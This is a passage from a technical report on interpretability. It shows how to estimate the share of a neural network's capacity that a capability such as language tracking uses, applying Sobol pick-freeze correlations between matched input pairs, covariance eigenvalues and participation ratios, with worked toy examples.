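# Estimating how much of a neural network's capacity a capability uses, from correlations between its activations

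## What capacity means and what activations can show about it

The capacity of a neural network is, loosely, how much it can represent and compute at a given size. A network uses the same internal machinery for many things, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) want to know how much of that machinery any one capability uses. One way to estimate this is to compare the network's internal state on two inputs that match in one respect and differ in all others, such as two French sentences that have nothing in common except being French. The more alike the two states are, the more of the representation presumably serves what the inputs share. Quantifying this requires some statistics and several assumptions. It also requires choosing what "how much" means, because the phrase can refer to at least five different quantities, and their values can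 differ greatly.

In this report, a capability is something the network can do, and we study it through the information the network must represent to do it. The running example is a language model that tracks which language a text is in. To continue a French text in French, the model has to represent somewhere that the text is French.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the current vector, and usually from the vectors of earlier tokens too, and adds it to the current vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer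 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the network's vector at one layer and one token position for one input.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, meaning that each layer takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers. The model carries four parallel residual streams and mixes them with learned weights at every layer, rather than using plain addition. Each token position therefore holds 28,672 numbers, and anyone studying the activations has to choose among the streams or use them all. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of models built this way, notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The language models in the experiments below all have a single stream.

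### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models each feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This is a hypothesis, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

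In a toy network, each activation is a pair of numbers. Language has the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of +1 for French and −1 for English. Topic has the direction (0.8, −0.6), with a strength of +3 for cooking and −3 for football. A recipe written in French produces the activation 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.0, −1.0).

| Text | Language | Topic | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | +1 | +3 | (3.0, −1.0) |
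| French match report | +1 | −3 | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| English recipe | −1 | +3 | (1.8, −2.6) |
| English match report | −1 | −3 | (−3.0, 1.0) |

Both numbers change with both features, so neither represents the language alone. We can still easily recover the language by multiplying each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of the language direction and adding the products. For the French recipe, this gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.0.

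A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. This works when only a few features are present at a time. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains, a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles, and a few small overlaps do little harm.

### Variance, covariance and eigenvalues

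The mean of a set of activations is their average, computed separately for each coordinate. In the toy network it is (0, 0). The variance of a list of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. In the toy network it is 6.12 for the first coordinate and 3.88 for the second. The total variance of the activations is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, which here is 10.

Covariance measures whether two lists of numbers move together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance of the toy network's two coordinates is −3.84, so when one is high the other tends to be low. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so it lies between −1 and 1. Here it is −0.79. A covariance matrix is the table of all the variances and covariances among the coordinates. It is 2 by 2 for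 the toy network and 7,168 by 7,168 for a stream as wide as DeepSeek's.

Cosine similarity compares two single vectors. It is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. The French recipe and the English recipe have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The two French texts have one of −0.8, because their topics differ and topic is the stronger feature. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity does not subtract the mean first, so adding 10 to every coordinate of every activation raises that of the two French texts from −0.8 to 0.93, although the variances and covariances do not change.

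*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, notes that a few "rogue" dimensions have disproportionately high means and variances. These dimensions would dominate any analysis of the raw numbers, so the study first divides each dimension by its standard deviation.

The last tool is the eigenvalue. Every covariance matrix has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary without correlation. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along it, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance. In the toy network, the eigenvalues are 9 along the topic direction and 1 along the language direction. The eigenvectors match the features here only because the two features are uncorrelated, unequal in strength and at right angles, which is seldom true of features in real networks. If a few eigenvalues are large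 and the rest tiny, the activations stay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) counts how many directions account for 95% of the variation in each language's activations in Llama 3 8B. In the first and last few layers, relatively few directions are enough.

### Five answers to one question

We could measure how much of its capacity a model uses to track the language of a text as a share of the variance of its activations, or as a number of dimensions, features or parameters. We could also measure how much this tracking harms the model's other abilities when its size is fixed.

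In the toy network, language accounts for 1 unit of variance out of 10, a variance share of 10%. This share is the quantity that comparing matched inputs estimates most directly, but it depends on the inputs as well as the network. If only one text in a hundred is French, the variance due to language drops from 1 to about 0.04 and its share to about 0.4%, even though the network's weights are the same.

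Counted in dimensions, language takes up one of the toy model's two, or 50%. For larger models, the answer depends heavily on whether we count the dimensions language needs or the dimensions it occupies. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that 30 extra dimensions can suffice for 7,000 languages, while keeping translations close together and preserving the relations among meanings within each language. They then trained small transformers on up to 100 languages. In the one training set-up where they counted dimensions, the differences between translations came to occupy as much as half of those available. This count runs high because it uses singular values, which are in effect the square roots of eigenvalues, and taking square roots gives minor directions more weight. Still, the counting method alone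 can hardly explain why the differences occupied up to half the dimensions with at most 100 languages, when 30 extra dimensions can suffice for 7,000.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examines the same spread more closely, by measuring how a model's activation changes when a mathematics problem is translated between eleven languages. If each language added a fixed vector, ten directions would capture all of these changes, since eleven points can differ along ten directions at most. At the layer where ten directions did worst, somewhat past the middle of the network, they captured between 24% and 46% of the squared length of the changes, depending on the model and the method of choosing directions. (This is a share of the differences between translations, not of total variance.) In one of the models, on another set of problems, going from ten directions to a hundred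 raised the figure from 48% to 74%. Some of what remains may have little to do with language identity, because translation also changes the wording and perhaps the representation of the mathematics. But the activations still carried information about language identity after Punglia and colleagues removed the directions. A new classifier trained on what was left named the language with an accuracy above 99.7%.

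Language seems to take up little capacity when measured by counting features. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For most of the ten languages tested, a single dictionary entry, or feature, stood out as far more active on that language than on the others, and some languages had a strong second one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that such features identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a widely used text classifier. One feature for French is compatible with ten directions missing more than half of the variation between translations, because a feature can flag French without containing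 everything that French changes in the activation. The count also depends on the dictionary, since one of another size might divide up the same activations differently.

Parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers a network computes with, and an activation does not show how many of them produced it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and a width of 7,168. A single neuron of the simplest kind would need 7,168 weights to read a vector of that width and another 7,168 to add one direction back. So producing a direction that takes up 1/7,168 of the width could take less than a hundred-millionth of the parameters.

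Tracking language may take little capacity in practice. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a small subset of neurons, often in the early and late layers, had disproportionate control over the language a model selects. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that language identity is recoverable at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. These findings are compatible because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, information in the residual stream persists until some layer deletes it. A few neurons near the start could therefore make language identity recoverable at every later layer, so its presence at every layer is weak evidence that every layer uses parameters to track it.

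In the remaining sense, the capacity a capability uses is how much worse it makes the network at everything else. This can be measured by training two networks of the same size, one with the capability and one without, and comparing how well they do other things. For languages, the effect is called the curse of multilinguality, which is the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse as its training covers more languages. (Handling a language takes more than recognising it, so the curse reflects more than the capability in the running example.) Bafna and colleagues looked for the effect under eight combinations of training and evaluation conditions. In four, all their measures deteriorated as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, and these were generally the conditions in which the languages under test kept a large amount of training text.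 This suggests that the deterioration in these small models comes more from a shortage of text per language than from a shortage of dimensions, so a network can get worse at other things even when it has dimensions to spare.

### Why anyone wants the number

Such an estimate is most useful to people who want to change a model. If developers find an unwanted behaviour, it helps to know whether the behaviour occupies a small, separable part of the model or is spread throughout it, and what else the model would lose if they removed it.

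Experiments on language tracking give mixed evidence about whether a capability is a separable part of a network. Deng and colleagues found that removing a language's two leading features made the model's predictions much worse on texts in that language but had far less effect on texts in other languages, which suggests a separable part. Yet in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it also worsened predictions on Spanish texts. Punglia and colleagues made a gentler edit to Qwen2.5-7B, weakening ten language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the proportion of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%.

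Removing a small representation can also significantly impair a model. Anthropic describes a set of internal patterns in its model Claude that are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations, and calls them the J-space. When its researchers prevented Claude from using these patterns, the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

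## From a correlation between matched inputs to a share of variance

Suppose a researcher draws a text at random from a large mixed collection, then draws a second text that is in the same language but otherwise random. The researcher records the model's activation for each text and centres both activations by subtracting the mean over the whole collection. If contributions add up, the first centred activation is x = s + u, where s comes from the text's language and u from everything else, such as its topic and style. The second is x′ = s + u′, where u′ has the same distribution as u and is independent of both u and s.

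Writing E[ ] for the average over many pairs, the dot product x · x′ (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products) splits into four terms:

E[x · x′] = E[s · s] + E[s · u′] + E[u · s] + E[u · u′]

The last three are zero, because each multiplies two independent quantities whose means are zero. The first is the variance due to language, S. The dot product of an activation with itself averages S + U, the total variance, where U is the variance of u. So

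E[x · x′] / E[x · x] = S / (S + U)

This is the variance share of language. It also equals the correlation between the two activations, computed over all coordinates together, because x and x′ have the same variance.

In the toy network of the previous section, language accounts for 1 unit of variance out of 10. If we start with a French recipe and redraw the topic, half the time the partner is another French recipe, and the dot product is 10. Otherwise the partner is a French match report, and the dot product is −8. The average is 1, and dividing it by the total variance of 10 gives the correct share, 10%.

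A redraw must be allowed to repeat the old value. If the researcher always picked a different topic, each product would be −8 and the estimated "share" would be −80%. More generally, suppose that everything except the language is one of K equally likely alternatives, and the two texts never have the same one. A true share p then shows up as a correlation of (Kp − 1)/(K − 1). With 100 alternatives, a true share of 10% becomes 9.1%, but with five it becomes −12.5%, and with two it becomes −80%.

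### When to square the correlation

The correlation between the members of a matched pair is itself the share of each member's variance that comes from s, without squaring. Many people would square it first, but the squared correlation measures how well one member predicts the other. UConn's *Coefficient of Determination*, a teaching page on research methods, gives the standard rule for that case: if reading scores and verbal IQ scores correlate at 0.80, then 0.64 of the variance in one goes with variance in the other. Predicting one member from the other is different from measuring the share that comes from s, because x also contains u and is therefore an imperfect stand-in for s.

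Squaring is right when the second input lacks u and nothing takes its place. Then x′ = s. The average dot product is still S, but the variance of x′ is now S as well, so the correlation is

S / √((S + U) × S) = √(S / (S + U))

and its square is the share. Suppose an activation consists of 100 independent pieces of equal variance, and the correlation is 0.9. If the pieces that are not shared were redrawn, 90 of the 100 are shared. If they simply vanished, 81 are. For weak correlations the choice matters far more: 0.1 means a share of 10% in one case and 1% in the other.

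Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the squared version in a footnote to a post on how language models process recent tokens. In the footnote's hypothetical example, there are 100 independently varying pieces of information, and a cosine similarity of 0.9 suggests that about 81 are shared. The team was comparing activations on full prompts with activations on the same prompts cut to their last few tokens. Squaring is right for this comparison if the information lost by cutting the earlier text is replaced by nothing in the activation. If the model replaces it with something else that varies from prompt to prompt, squaring gives too low an estimate.

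One formula covers both cases and the cases between them. Let p be the share of the first activation's variance that comes from s, and p′ the same share for the second. If s has the same size in both and the rest is independent, the correlation is √(p × p′). Redrawing makes the two shares equal, so the correlation is p. Removal makes p′ equal to 1, so the correlation is √p. If s accounts for 95% of the variance in the activation from a shortened prompt, a correlation of 0.9 implies that p is 0.81/0.95, or about 85%.

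### When the shared part changes size

A researcher can avoid the choice by using the original ratio, E[x · x′]/E[x · x], instead of the correlation. Whether u was redrawn or removed, the numerator is S and the denominator is the variance of the complete activation. With the 100 pieces, the ratio is 90/100 in the first case and 81/100 in the second. The denominator has to come from the complete input, because the activation on the shortened input contains only s, and dividing by its variance would give 100%.

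This assumes that s is equally large in both activations. If s is c times as large in the second, the ratio is multiplied by c. Normalisation can easily cause this, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to each layer. When u disappears, the rescaling stretches what is left. In the example, the remaining 81 pieces have a length of 9, whereas the full 100 had a length of 10. Stretching them to 10 raises the average dot product from 81 to 90, so the ratio becomes 90% instead of 81%.

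The error is also no longer detectable from the averages. Both activations have a variance of 100 and their average dot product is 90, exactly as if 90 pieces were shared and 10 redrawn. Reading the residual stream before the rescaling reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because each layer has already computed its additions from a rescaled copy.

The change in size can also be much larger. According to the Google DeepMind post, models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a "resting position", where the activation vector is very long. Cutting a prompt can turn an ordinary full stop into a resting position.

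An experiment that redraws the unshared material is generally easier to interpret than one that deletes it. With redrawing, both texts come from the same distribution, so rescaling affects them in the same way and the ratio is a correct variance share for the rescaled activations. That share may differ somewhat from the share before rescaling.

### Pick-freeze estimation

Statisticians have used this estimator for decades in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input of a model affects its output. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proposed a way to estimate the effect of any group of inputs by random sampling. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, considered the main breakthrough to be that the method needs only the model's output values. It therefore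 works on a neural network, where the inputs are properties of the text, usually called factors, and the output is the activation.

The method is now called "pick-freeze", because the researcher freezes the factor of interest and picks new values for all the others. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (Janon, Klein and colleagues, 2013) defines the quantity it estimates, the first-order Sobol index, as Var(E[Y|X])/Var(Y), where Y is the output and X is the frozen factor. In the running example, E[Y|X] is the average activation over all texts in one language, and the index is the variance of that average across languages divided by the total variance.

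With this definition, the derivation no longer has to assume that contributions add. Let s be the average centred activation for a language. Two texts drawn independently in that language each have an expected centred activation of s, so the expected dot product of their centred activations is s · s, however complicated the variation within the language is. Averaging s · s over languages gives S.

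Janon and colleagues dealt with outputs that are single numbers, whereas an activation has thousands of coordinates. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, extended the index to vectors. They add up the covariances between matching coordinates and divide by the sum of the variances. In matrix terms, this is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the cross-covariance, which is the matrix of covariances between first and second members of pairs, divided by the trace of the ordinary covariance matrix. With N pairs and m for the mean of all 2N activations, their estimator is

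share ≈ Σ (x − m) · (x′ − m) / Σ ½(|x − m|² + |x′ − m|²)

where both sums run over the pairs. It uses both members of each pair to estimate the mean and the variance. Janon and colleagues proved for single outputs that, in large samples, this is at least as precise as using only the first members, and strictly more precise unless the true share is 0 or 1.

The covariances and variances are each summed over coordinates before dividing, because an average of the coordinates' separate correlations depends on the choice of axes. In the toy network, language's share of the variance is 5.9% in the first coordinate and 16.5% in the second, which average to 11.2%. If the axes are rotated to line up with the language and topic directions, the separate correlations become 100% and 0%, and their average becomes 50%, although the network represents exactly the same things. The pooled ratio is 10% either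 way. Gamboa and colleagues proved that, among indices that weight the covariances by a fixed matrix of full rank, only the pooled ratio is unaffected by every rotation.

The ratio does change if a researcher rescales coordinates individually. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, to limit the influence of "rogue" dimensions, turns the pooled ratio into the average of the separate correlations, which is 11.2% in the toy network. Gamboa and colleagues also considered an index that first equalizes the variance in all directions. It gives language 50% in the toy network, which looks more like a count of dimensions than a share of variance. They preferred the simpler index, partly because the alternative may require inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which is difficult when activations have thousands of coordinates.

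These estimates take a modest amount of compute for a language model. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) puts the number of model runs at 2n for estimating one share from n pairs, and (K + 1)n for K shares, because every factor can reuse the first member of each pair. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Gamboa and colleagues tried their estimator on a simulated weight on a spring, with the weight's position at 800 moments as the output. With a sample size of 2,000, they estimated the share due to damping at 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8% to 2.2%. So thousands of pairs may be too few to distinguish a very small share from zero.

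With only two languages, a researcher could average the activations for each language and compare the averages instead of using pairs. Pairs are more useful when the factor has many values, such as the exact meaning of a sentence, because two texts for each meaning are enough and collecting hundreds may be impossible. *Efficient influence functions for Sobol' indices under two designs of experiments* (2024) compares the two approaches in general and finds that having two outputs for each value of the factor considerably simplifies estimation.

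### Similar procedures in computer vision

Interpretability has no standard, named procedure for estimating capacity in this way, so the method has to be assembled from sensitivity analysis, neuroscience and interpretability itself. The closest existing method comes from research on image networks. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) gives a network pairs of images that share one concept, and correlates each neuron's activation on the first image with its activation on the second. Each concept gets a score based on the unsquared correlations, and a "residual" concept, covering everything else, gets the highest possible score. A softmax (which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials) then converts the scores into numbers of neurons.

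A test of this procedure used coloured handwritten digits and two networks, each with 64 neurons in the layer under study. In a network trained to reproduce the images, the procedure assigned 12 neurons to the digit and 19 to the colour. In a network trained to classify the digits regardless of colour, it assigned more neurons to the digit (22) and fewer to the colour (11), as expected.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, used the procedure to test whether image classifiers use more of their capacity for the shapes of objects or for their textures. In ResNet50, a standard classifier, they assigned 349 of 2,048 neurons to shape and 692 to texture. When they trained the same architecture on images with scrambled textures, they assigned 536 to shape and 477 to texture. They also tested classifiers that see only small patches of an image and so can hardly use shape. In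 the classifier with the smallest patches, they assigned 276 neurons to shape and 841 to texture. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) applies the method to an object's location and its class, and notes that comparing the two requires only the differences between scores.

The counts are informative for comparing networks, but they are not shares of variance. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) covers 624 image models and uses the average correlation across neurons as the score. With that score, a network whose correlations were zero for both shape and texture would still have 21% of its neurons assigned to each. The softmax also forces the counts to add up to the whole layer, which may explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.91) the paper reports between the counts of shape and texture neurons.

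We can work backwards from the ResNet50 counts to the average correlations. Islam and colleagues describe the score as a sum over neurons, but they presumably used an average too, because a sum would imply average correlations above 0.999 for both shape and texture, which is hardly possible. If so, the average correlation was about 0.62 for pairs with the same texture and −0.06 for pairs with the same shape.

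The negative figure probably results from the pairing. Islam and colleagues rendered every image in the same five textures, and the two images in a shape pair always had different textures. Inverting the earlier formula with K = 5 turns −0.06 into a share of about 15%. The texture figure needs almost no correction, because those pairs came from many images. Texture would then account for about four times as much variance as shape in the average neuron, rather than twice as much, as the neuron counts suggest. This is a reconstruction from published counts, but it shows how much the softmax and the pairing can affect the estimate.

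### Shared-variable pairs and minimal pairs

The pairs so far, called shared-variable pairs, agree only in what the capability must track, so their correlation equals the capability's share of the variance. A researcher can also use minimal pairs, which differ only in what the capability must track, such as a text and its translation. Then x = s + u and x′ = s′ + u, so the correlation is U/(S + U), the share of everything else, and the capability's share is 1 minus the correlation. In the toy network, pairs with the same topic and a redrawn language have a correlation of 90%, so language's share is 10%.

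Sobol' gives a more direct formula for minimal pairs: half the average squared distance between the two activations. Subtracting the activations cancels whatever the pair has in common, and half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance. In the toy network, a French recipe and an English recipe are 2 apart, so the squared distance is 4. Half the time the redraw produces the same language and the distance is 0. The average squared distance is therefore 2, and the variance due to language is half of that, or 1.

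Real minimal pairs seldom include such repeats, because a translation is normally in a different language from the original. Without repeats, the formula overstates the variance by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K equally likely languages, so the estimate is double the true value with two languages and 10% too high with eleven. Dividing the estimate by this factor corrects it.

Minimal pairs can be far more precise when the share is small. In the toy network, a standard error of one percentage point takes about 8,100 shared-variable pairs but only about 100 minimal pairs, because the dot products of shared-variable pairs swing between 10 and −8 around an average of 1. The gap is usually smaller in a real network, where the unshared part spreads over many directions and the dot products of unrelated vectors stay closer to zero. If the 9 units of topic variance were spread evenly over 100 directions,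 roughly 80 shared-variable pairs would be enough. Sobol' proved that dot products are at least as precise as squared distances for shared-variable pairs, and that the reverse holds for minimal pairs.

The two designs agree only if the contributions of language and everything else add. Suppose language alone accounts for 4 units of variance, everything else alone for 5, and the interaction between them for 1. An interaction means, for example, that a model might represent French recipes in a way that can't be predicted from how it represents French text and recipes in general.

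| Design | What the pair has in common | Correlation | Estimated share of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-variable pairs | Language | 4/10 | 40% |
| Minimal pairs | Everything else | 5/10 | 1 − 5/10 = 50% |

Both answers are correct. The 40% is what language contributes by itself, and the 50% also includes what it contributes in combination with other things. Sobol' calls the second quantity the total index. The difference, 10%, is the interaction, so a researcher who can build both kinds of pairs can estimate it by subtraction.

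Without additivity, the shares from shared-variable pairs no longer add up to 100%, and the shortfall can be large. In the spring simulation, Gamboa and colleagues varied the mass, damping, spring stiffness and starting position. The four estimated shares add up to only 35%, which leaves about 65% for interactions.

In the extreme case, neither factor contributes anything alone. For example, an activation might be +1 for French recipes and English match reports, and −1 for English recipes and French match reports. Language's share of the variance would then be 0% when estimated from shared-variable pairs and 100% when estimated from minimal pairs.

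### The mean and other unwanted similarities

Both designs depend on subtracting the right mean. Adding 10 to both coordinates of the toy network earlier made two dissimilar French texts look alike. It also adds 200 to every average dot product, which raises the uncentred ratio for language from 1/10 to 201/210, or 96%. Google DeepMind's team subtracted the mean because it had noticed that activations on different tokens often share a significant common component. Sobol' recommended subtracting even a rough guess at the mean, because variances computed as a small difference between large numbers lose accuracy.

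The mean has to cover the whole collection, across all languages. Subtracting a separate mean for each language would remove s and leave a share of zero. If the second inputs are shortened versions of the first, the two sets may have different means, so each set needs its own mean subtracted.

A simple control is to shuffle the second members, so that each text has a random partner, and recompute the ratio. It should be close to zero, and if it is not, the mean is probably wrong. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (Gamboa, Janon and colleagues, 2013) provides formal tests of whether a share differs from zero and whether one share is larger than another.

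Shuffling does not detect every problem, because the matched pairs may agree in more than the researcher intended. For example, the activations in each pair may come from the same token position, which also affects them. A better control uses pairs that share a position but are in different or randomly chosen languages. Suppose language contributes 1 unit of variance, position 2 and everything else 9. Pairs with the same language and position then have a correlation of 3/12, or 25%, while pairs with the same position but randomly chosen languages have a correlation of 2/12, or 17%. The difference, 8%, is language's share of the variance, provided that language and position do not interact.

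The languages in each control pair must be drawn at random and allowed to match, because forcing them to differ would push the control correlation too low and make language's share of the variance look too large.

### When factors are correlated

No control of this kind helps if all the French texts are recipes and all the English ones are match reports. Language and topic then always change together, so we cannot tell from the activations which of them is responsible. Sobol' indices avoid this problem by assumption. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) defines the standard indices for inputs that are independent random variables. Natural text violates this assumption because languages differ in the topics people write about, in formality and in much else.

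Consider a milder case, in which s and u each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.3. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. Language by itself accounts for 1/2.6, or 38%, and so does everything else. The remaining 0.6/2.6, or 23%, belongs to neither, since it exists only because the two vary together. Any rule for dividing it would be a convention. (If the covariance were −0.3, the total would be 1.4, each part would come to 71%, and the remainder would be −43%.)

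Matched pairs do not measure this 23% separately. Suppose that u rises on average by 0.3 for each unit of s, and the researcher draws the two texts both from natural French or both from natural English. The texts then share a language and, partly, the topics that go with it. The average activation for a language is 1.3 times s, its variance is 1.69, and the estimated share is 1.69/2.6, or 65%. The same calculation gives everything else 65% too, so the shares add up to 130%. Minimal pairs drawn in the same natural proportions give language 1 − 0.65, or 35%. Shared-variable pairs give the higher figure here, but they give the lower one when the factors are independent and interact. So if shared-variable pairs give a higher figure than minimal pairs, by more than chance would explain, correlated factors are a likely cause.

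The error can be largest for a weak factor that is correlated with a strong one. In the toy network, suppose that 80% of French texts are about cooking and 80% of English texts are about football. Two French texts now tend to have the same topic, and topic is a much stronger feature than language. The estimated share of variance due to language therefore rises from 10% to 42%, although neither the network nor the variance due to language alone has changed.

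Geneticists face the same difficulty with twins. Identical twins who grow up apart ideally share only their genes, so the correlation between them, not its square, estimates how much of a trait's variance is genetic. *Problem of genotype-environment correlation in the estimation of heritability* calls this the conceptually simplest method, but notes that it requires the twins' environments to be uncorrelated, which is difficult to achieve.

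Researchers who study networks have an easier time because they can write the inputs themselves. They can make topic and language independent by writing the same number of texts for each combination of the two. The resulting share of variance applies to that balanced collection and may not hold for the text the model processes in ordinary use.

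## From a share of variance to a number of dimensions

The variance share uses only the diagonal of the cross-covariance matrix. We also need the off-diagonal entries, which pair different coordinates, to find how many directions the shared variance occupies. Two capabilities can each account for 10% of the variance even if one uses a single direction and the other uses hundreds.

Take shared-variable pairs again, with centred activations x = s + u and x′ = s + u′. The outer product x x′ᵀ is a table of every coordinate of x multiplied by every coordinate of x′. Its average splits into four terms, just as the average dot product did, and again only the first is not zero:

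E[x x′ᵀ] = E[s sᵀ]

The cross-covariance therefore equals the covariance matrix of s, even though we never observe s by itself. Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe only s, the shared part, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of dimensions s occupies.

In the toy network, the cross-covariance between texts that share a language has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1, along the language direction (0.6, 0.8), and 0. Topic has nine times the variance of language but contributes nothing to the cross-covariance. The result would be the same if the topic and language directions were not perpendicular.

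The choice of inputs limits the count. With K languages, s has only K possible values, so it varies along at most K − 1 directions. Comparing French and English therefore gives at most one dimension, however the network tracks language. The count is more informative for factors with many values, such as the meaning of a sentence.

This limit holds even if contributions don't add, because s is then the average activation for each language and any interaction belongs to u. Minimal pairs have no such limit in that case. Half the average outer product of their differences, ½E[(x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ], equals the covariance of s when contributions add, but otherwise it also includes the interactions. This may partly explain why Punglia and colleagues found that translation among eleven languages changed activations along many more than ten directions.

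### The participation ratio

Estimated eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so counting the non-zero ones is impractical. The participation ratio is a softer count:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a tiny eigenvalue hardly changes this ratio but increases the count of non-zero eigenvalues by one.

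Suppose a network has a width of 100. A capability uses ten dimensions with a variance of 4 each, and everything else uses the other ninety with a variance of 1 each.

| Part of the activation | Dimensions | Total variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 40 | 40² / (10 × 16) = 10 |
| Everything else | 90 | 90 | 90² / (90 × 1) = 90 |
| Whole | 100 | 130 | 130² / (160 + 90) = 67.6 |

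The capability accounts for 31% of the variance but 10% of the dimensions. (Neither figure is an amount of information in bits.)

The participation ratios of the two parts are 10 and 90, but that of the whole is 67.6, not 100. If two parts occupy separate dimensions, have variance shares p and 1 − p, and have participation ratios D₁ and D₂, then the participation ratio D of the whole satisfies

1/D = p²/D₁ + (1 − p)²/D₂

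D equals D₁ + D₂ only if both parts have the same variance per effective dimension. Otherwise D is smaller, and it is smaller still if the parts overlap, as they do in superposition. Adding a part can also reduce D. If we add one direction with a variance of 100 to the ninety ordinary ones, the participation ratio falls from 90 to 3.6, although the activations now vary along 91 directions.

So we can't find a capability's dimensions by subtracting the participation ratio of the activation without it from the ratio with it. In the example, that would give 67.6 − 90, or about −22 dimensions. To find the capability's share of capacity, we should divide its own participation ratio by the width, which gives the correct 10%. Dividing by the whole activation's participation ratio would give 15%.

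The participation ratio also depends on how evenly the variance is distributed. Suppose one of the capability's ten dimensions had a variance of 22 and the other nine had variances of 2 each, so that the total was still 40. Its variance share would remain 31%, but its participation ratio would drop from 10 to 3.1. Eight directions would be needed to capture 90% of its variance, and all ten to capture 99%. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when the participation ratio is D, the D largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance. A participation ratio of 3 therefore does not mean that removing three directions would remove the capability.

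### The procedure step by step

1. Build shared-variable pairs. Redraw everything except the shared factor independently, and allow repeats. Record both activations at the same layer.
2. Subtract the mean over the whole collection from every activation.
3. Compute the outer product x x′ᵀ for each pair and average over pairs. Call the result C.
4. Symmetrise it by taking (C + Cᵀ)/2. The true matrix is symmetric, but chance makes the estimate slightly lopsided.
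5. Compute the eigenvalues. Their sum divided by the total variance is the variance share from the previous section.
6. Compute the participation ratio, with the correction for small samples described below.
7. Test the directions on pairs that played no part in finding them.

Step 5 includes a rough check on the sampling error. A true covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative ones in the estimate come from sampling error, and positive ones of similar size may well come from it too.

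For step 7, compute the eigenvectors from half of the pairs. In the other half, project both members of each pair onto each eigenvector, multiply the two projections and average the products over pairs. If an eigenvector reflects only chance, this average should be close to zero.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used a test of this kind on brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. They found directions using some of the scenes, then measured the covariance along those directions between repeated viewings of the others. As a control, they shuffled the image labels 5,000 times, which brought the average covariance to zero. The covariances in the unshuffled data were about ten times as large as the upper limits of the shuffled ones. Many directions were too weak to detect individually,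 so they averaged over groups of directions with similar ranks. Such averaging could also help with language models if a capability is spread thinly over many directions.

### Cross-validated PCA

Neuroscience has a close precedent for this procedure. A brain's response to an image varies between viewings, so two responses to the same image form a shared-variable pair. The image is the shared factor, and the brain's changing state and the recording noise are everything else.

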